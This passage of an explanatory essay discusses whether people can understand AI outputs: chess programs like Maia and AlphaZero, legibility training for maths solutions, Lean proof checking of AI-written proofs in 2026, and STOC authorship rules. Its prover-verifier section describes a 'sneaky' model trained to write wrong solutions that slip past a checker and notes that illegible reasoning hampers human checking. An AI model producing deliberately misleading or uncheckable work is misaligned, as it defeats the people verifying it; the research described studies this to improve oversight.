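Maia is much weaker than Leela, but the gap can be estimated only roughly because their rating scales aren't comparable. Twelve million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 on its own scale. The same number of human games produced a Maia that imitates players rated 1900 at most. A program that played like a good club player would lose almost every game to one that can beat the world champion. Maia may be somewhat stronger than the people it learned from, because always playing the most popular move avoids many of the blunders individual players make.

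Most of this gap comes from the choice of players to imitate. A version trained on grandmasters would presumably be much stronger, so Maia doesn't show how much strength a program must lose to play like a human.

Later work has improved the predictions. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's separate versions with a single model that considers both players' ratings, and it predicts moves of almost every quality better than the original. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) uses Maia as its baseline and criticizes it for not explicitly modeling the thinking behind a move. If the 25% improvement in the paper's full title is relative to an accuracy of about 52%, its method would predict roughly 65% of moves correctly.

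### Imitating people and being understandable to them

Maia plays like a person, but its calculation is as opaque as Leela's. A club player may find its moves natural without knowing how the network chose them, and some of those natural moves are blunders. An endgame program built on goals can play perfectly, which people don't, but a person can still follow it.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player's next move will be a blunder, which they define as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A chess teacher could use this to find positions where a particular student is likely to blunder.

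A system that imitates an expert is less useful for a second opinion. If it learned to predict a physician's decisions, it would give her the same answer even when she was wrong.

### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its network's activity. Its concepts probably overlap only partly with people's, judging by a different network that plays at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts from that network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

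In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because a concept that separates two such strong versions is likely to be advanced.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and others it rejects. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, up to 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights, which they call a concept vector, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one. In symbols, they choose *v* to

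minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of numbers after *t* steps of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the same for the rejected line. The score is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. (All-zero weights would satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation must also require some gap between the scores.) Suppose the lists have only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) separate the two lines using only the second number, giving scores of 5 and 1.

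This produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless. The researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the program learned more from these positions than from random ones taken from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

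The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

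The novelty test compares games, so passing it means that human play doesn't express the concept well. A grandmaster might know the concept but rarely get to use it, or consider it too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell the players what the concepts were and had no names for them.

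In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this way of combining them was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

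All four players improved. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given these counts and a total of 11 extra puzzles solved, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be luck but is much weaker evidence than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

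A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Puzzles went to the first or last stage at random, so the later ones shouldn't have been easier on average. But after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players already look for unusual ideas, so they would be less affected. Their experiment with the weaker program did have the right comparison, because they also trained it on random positions. They could have done the same with people by testing each grandmaster on some concepts the player hadn't studied, though this would have taken more of the players' time.

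### Changing the expert instead of the machine

Michie and Johnston argue for the human window by saying, "People's mental structures cannot be changed, so we must change the machines'." The grandmasters' results are some evidence that this claim is too strong. If experts can learn a machine's concepts, designers don't always have to limit the machine to concepts that experts already have. The models for eye scans and knee X-rays used only concepts that clinicians had named in advance.

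How much experts can learn from engines is unclear. Filtering removed nearly all of the candidate concepts before any person saw them, and the four grandmasters who learned from the rest were among the best players alive. After the lesson, they still missed more than half of the puzzles. Roycroft had a whole table to study but mastered only part of one endgame. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters still remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them.

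Learning a concept also doesn't let a grandmaster tell whether AlphaZero chose its move in a new position because of that concept or for some other reason. But she can play out the line and see whether it works, which is usually what she needs to know.

Radiologists could study examples chosen in the same way, perhaps scans that a network classifies correctly and most radiologists get wrong. But the grandmasters could treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer because it plays so much better than they do. With scans, someone would first have to confirm each diagnosis with a biopsy or by following the patient over time. Otherwise, the radiologists might learn the network's mistakes.

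## Mathematical solutions and proofs that experts may be unable to follow

A grandmaster who doesn't understand one of AlphaZero's moves can test it by playing out the line, but to check a mathematical solution, someone has to read it and look for a wrong step. Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check a written solution. Researchers have measured how much accuracy a language model loses when they train it to write more legibly.

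### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for right answers, its solutions became harder to judge. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes checking these solutions as checking those from a model with less of this training.

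The researchers then tried a different kind of training, in which a large model called the prover writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. It repeats these steps:

1. The verifier studies solutions marked right or wrong and learns to predict which are right.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write right solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
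4. The verifier trains again, with the new solutions and their true marks included.

Suppose the verifier gives a score of 0.9 to a correct solution that writes out every step, 0.6 to a correct solution that skips two steps, and 0.7 to a wrong solution with a well-hidden error. The helpful prover learns to write out every step because that gets a higher score. The sneaky prover scores 0.7 with its wrong solution, but in the next round the verifier is trained on that solution, labeled as wrong, and learns to look for similar errors. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to reward neat writing, and the helpful prover would then learn to write neatly.

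Only the small verifier took part in the training, but the effect carried over to people. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. A developer would release only the helpful prover, which wasn't trained to hide its mistakes. Still, a reader who doesn't know how a model was trained can't treat a solution's clarity as a sign that the solution is right.

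Legibility training improved accuracy only about half as much as training for right answers alone. For example, if ordinary training raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, legibility training would raise it from 60% to about 70%.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up less performance for a smaller gain in legibility. An early version of its R1 model, which it had rewarded mainly for right answers, mixed languages in its chain of thought. The company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so a 200-word passage meant to be in English would earn 0.9 if 180 of its words were English. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this made the model slightly less accurate, but it kept the reward because people preferred text they could read. The reward secures only minimal legibility, since reasoning in a single language can still be impossible to follow.

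Later studies disagree about whether the loss in performance is unavoidable. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), researchers trained models on several kinds of written reasoning and asked 100 people to rate how understandable each kind was. Models trained on R1's own reasoning performed best, but people rated that reasoning the least understandable.

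Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning. That suggests the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But when the model attempted the same question many times, its more legible attempts were right about as often as the others. So the model may sometimes be able to reach the same answer with legible reasoning, even if it needs the illegible parts once it has written them.

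These results are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by legibility. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some test whether a weaker model can catch bad answers, while others ask people, or another AI model, whether the text is easy to follow. A text can also make sense line by line and still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in, according to the same paper. A teacher checking school maths will probably notice such a gap, but in a proof at the edge of current research, even a specialist may not know whether the missing step is easy or impossible.

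### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is software that refuses to accept any gap. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition of a proof that the mathematician David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, ending in the theorem. Each statement *A*ᵢ must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier entries in the list, some *A*ⱼ and "*A*ⱼ implies *A*ᵢ". A very short piece of such a list might be:

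1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

Software can confirm that line 3 follows just by comparing symbols, without using the meaning of "even". (A complete proof would also derive the other two lines from the axioms.) Lean, the checker that AI companies used for many of their proofs in 2026, has a more elaborate logic but works on the same principle. A person or an AI model writes the proof as computer code, and Lean confirms every step or rejects the proof. Discussing two AI proofs released the day before, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this as a much higher standard than journals normally demand (Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

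In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line per second without sleeping would take about 200 days, but nobody has to read the steps because a computer can check Lean proofs.

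People have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The version appears to state that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false.

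That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a company announces a proof that infinitely many primes end in 7, but its Lean code states only that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the announced result would still be unproved.

For some theorems, checking the statement alone takes a lot of work. The AI company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement, and that nobody encountered so far had claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof checker Lean accepted the proof, because a wrong definition would probably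 have made the theorem false.

A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems in them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly assume that a paper with Lean code had been checked.

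Even running the checker can be difficult. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker could also contain a bug, and Lean has had one that affected which proofs it accepted. Using other, separately written checkers on the same proof makes it much less likely that a bug has let through a false theorem.

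### Three results and who understood them

Three results from late 2026 show how differently checking and understanding can be divided between people and machines.

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof in late October. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company gave this proof and two other results to teams of outside experts. Each team was to understand and verify the proof it received, check whether that proof credited earlier work, write an explanation for human readers, and decide how to release the material.

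The physicist David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills team, whose task was to "interpret an AI result", according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. On November 3, the team was still checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On November 12, *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) said in its subtitle that nobody could fully make sense of the proof.

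The committee had finished checking the first submission by November 25. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem was at first a little too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

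Five leading experts took about a month to establish what the computer had proved. They could do that without knowing why the proof works, and they were still planning meetings to help people understand it.

**The spanning-tree algorithm** finds the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. If roads between three towns would cost 1, 2 and 3 million dollars, the cheapest way to connect all three is to build the first two. Computer scientists wanted a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The best known method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows so slowly it would never exceed 4 for a network anyone could build. Closing that gap was therefore a theoretical problem, but it had been open for decades.

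*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), posted on November 23 by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, closed the problem named in its title. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with very little intellectual help from people. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Three experts therefore understood the proof before anyone else saw it, and other readers got a version that people had rewritten.

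**The invariant subspace problem** concerns operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another, as a rotation does. When ordinary space rotates about a vertical axis, points on the axis stay on the axis and points on the floor stay on the floor, so the axis and the floor are invariant subspaces. The problem is whether every operator of a well-behaved kind has an invariant subspace when the space has infinitely many dimensions. For example, one operator shifts an endless list of numbers one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. It turns any list that starts with 0 into another list that starts with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

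On December 2, Anthropic released a five-page proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Its model Claude had constructed an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the whole space and the zero vector, which don't count. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reports that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself independently reran the Lean code, and three different checkers accepted it.

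It also confirmed that the code describes Hilbert spaces, where one can measure angles as well as lengths. The question was still open for these spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in some of the more general Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have added little.

| Result | What checked the steps | Who had followed the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills theory | Lean | nobody completely by November 12, according to Antipov |
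| Spanning trees | its three authors | the same three authors, before posting it |
| Invariant subspaces | Lean and other checkers | researchers at Anthropic, before releasing it |

The day after Anthropic released the counterexample, Antipov (2026) noted in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that mathematicians outside the company had not yet given their opinion. But any specialist who wants to can work through the five pages. The formal version relies on almost 56,000 definitions and earlier results, most of them presumably standard mathematics that the paper could take for granted. Specialists already know much of that, so a proof written for them can be short even when the version for a computer is enormous.

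The spanning-tree paper also suggests that making a proof readable reduces performance less than training for legibility did in Kirchner's experiment. Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to solve problems and write clearly at the same time, and its accuracy rose only about half as much as with training for right answers alone. Khanna, Putterman and Song instead rewrote a finished solution. This took work but didn't make the result less correct, because a rewritten proof can be checked again. The new version also doesn't need to describe how the AI found the idea, since a proof can be checked without that information, unlike a language model's account of why it chose a diagnosis.

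### What people gain by understanding a certified proof

Some AI proofs are perhaps much harder to read than they need to be. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, read the proof the night it came out. In a reaction published on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said the paper was "impossible to read" without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to assemble basic claims from different parts of the text.

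The proof depends on a strange recursive code that the AI invented. Moshkovitz suspected that there might be another proof, based on a more natural code that specialists already know. If she is right, the theorem doesn't require such an unfamiliar argument, but nobody can be sure until someone finds the other proof. The conjecture already has a Lean certificate, so anyone looking for a better proof knows that the statement is true.

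On October 7, the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. In an update two days later, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argued that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would use them for other things, some of them practical. That is the best reason to want more than Lean's confirmation that a theorem is true, which doesn't show which idea made the proof work or where else a mathematician might try it.

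Aaronson makes an exception for the case where people leave the understanding and applying to AI models too. If a model can read another model's proof and reuse its ideas, progress in mathematics no longer requires human understanding, though people may still value that understanding for its own sake. Aaronson thinks the Association for Human Mathematics went much too far when it condemned OpenAI's release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

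Understanding also comes in degrees. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that a formula called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. A day later, Aaronson said that both proofs seemed to compress something and then apply diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object different from everything on a list. He also explained how that technique probably got around an obstacle that had blocked earlier attempts. He said he understood little so far, and he hadn't checked every step. But he already understood enough to discuss the proof with a colleague, which a certificate would not have made possible.

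### The STOC rules

If AI can write correct papers, an author may submit one without understanding it. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, introduced rules for 2027 to address this. The organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The conference is meant both to choose the best papers and to help researchers learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions does little to help others learn.

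The STOC organisers allow authors to use AI, but the call for papers requires them to disclose any substantial use. All listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the work. Each author can appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors won't rush to submit unfinished drafts.

Authors must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. The video can't supply a missing proof or correct an error in the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, so even a correct proof of an important theorem could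 be rejected.

This is a reasonable rule for a meeting where people come to learn, but a recorded talk is a weak test of understanding. An author could rehearse a clear script written by AI and deliver it well. The organisers were worried about authors who can't answer questions, and a recording doesn't show whether they can.

Live interviews would be a better test, and they might be feasible. The public list of STOC submissions contains 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years and above the official forecast of 1,200 to 1,600. At 25 minutes each, interviews would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. If three members attended each interview, each member would spend 21 hours. The organisers describe all the rules as experiments, so they may well try something else next time.

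### Why a diagnosis has no proof checker

With a proof checker like Lean, mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. A physician can't get the same assurance about a diagnosis. Once mathematicians agree on a theorem's exact statement, the text of a proof contains everything needed to check it. But whether a man with a fever and chest pain has a blood clot depends on what is in his lungs, and his medical record may be wrong about that.

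A program could confirm that a diagnostic system had applied its rules correctly, but without access to the patient it could not confirm that the information entered was accurate. If a physician using MYCIN mistyped the result of a Gram stain, every later step could be valid and the recommended antibiotic could still be wrong.

Correct findings wouldn't solve the problem either, because medical rules are mostly about what is likely. Suppose a flawless calculation gives the man an 80% chance of having a clot. One in five patients like him doesn't have one, and rechecking the arithmetic can't show whether he is one of them. Unlike an axiom, the 80% figure may not hold at every hospital, because it comes from earlier patients, and another hospital may see different people or record symptoms differently.

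Medicine's closest equivalent to a proof checker is a further test on the patient. If an opaque system suggests a clot, a scan of the arteries may show it, and the physician can then treat the patient without knowing why the system suggested it. But scans miss some clots and sometimes show ones that aren't there. They also take time, and some carry risks. A biopsy is more conclusive for many cancers, but no surgeon would biopsy every patient a computer flagged.

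A physician may have to start antibiotics for suspected sepsis before any test can confirm or rule it out. If the patient recovers, the physician may never find out whether the warning was right, because the patient might have recovered without the drugs.
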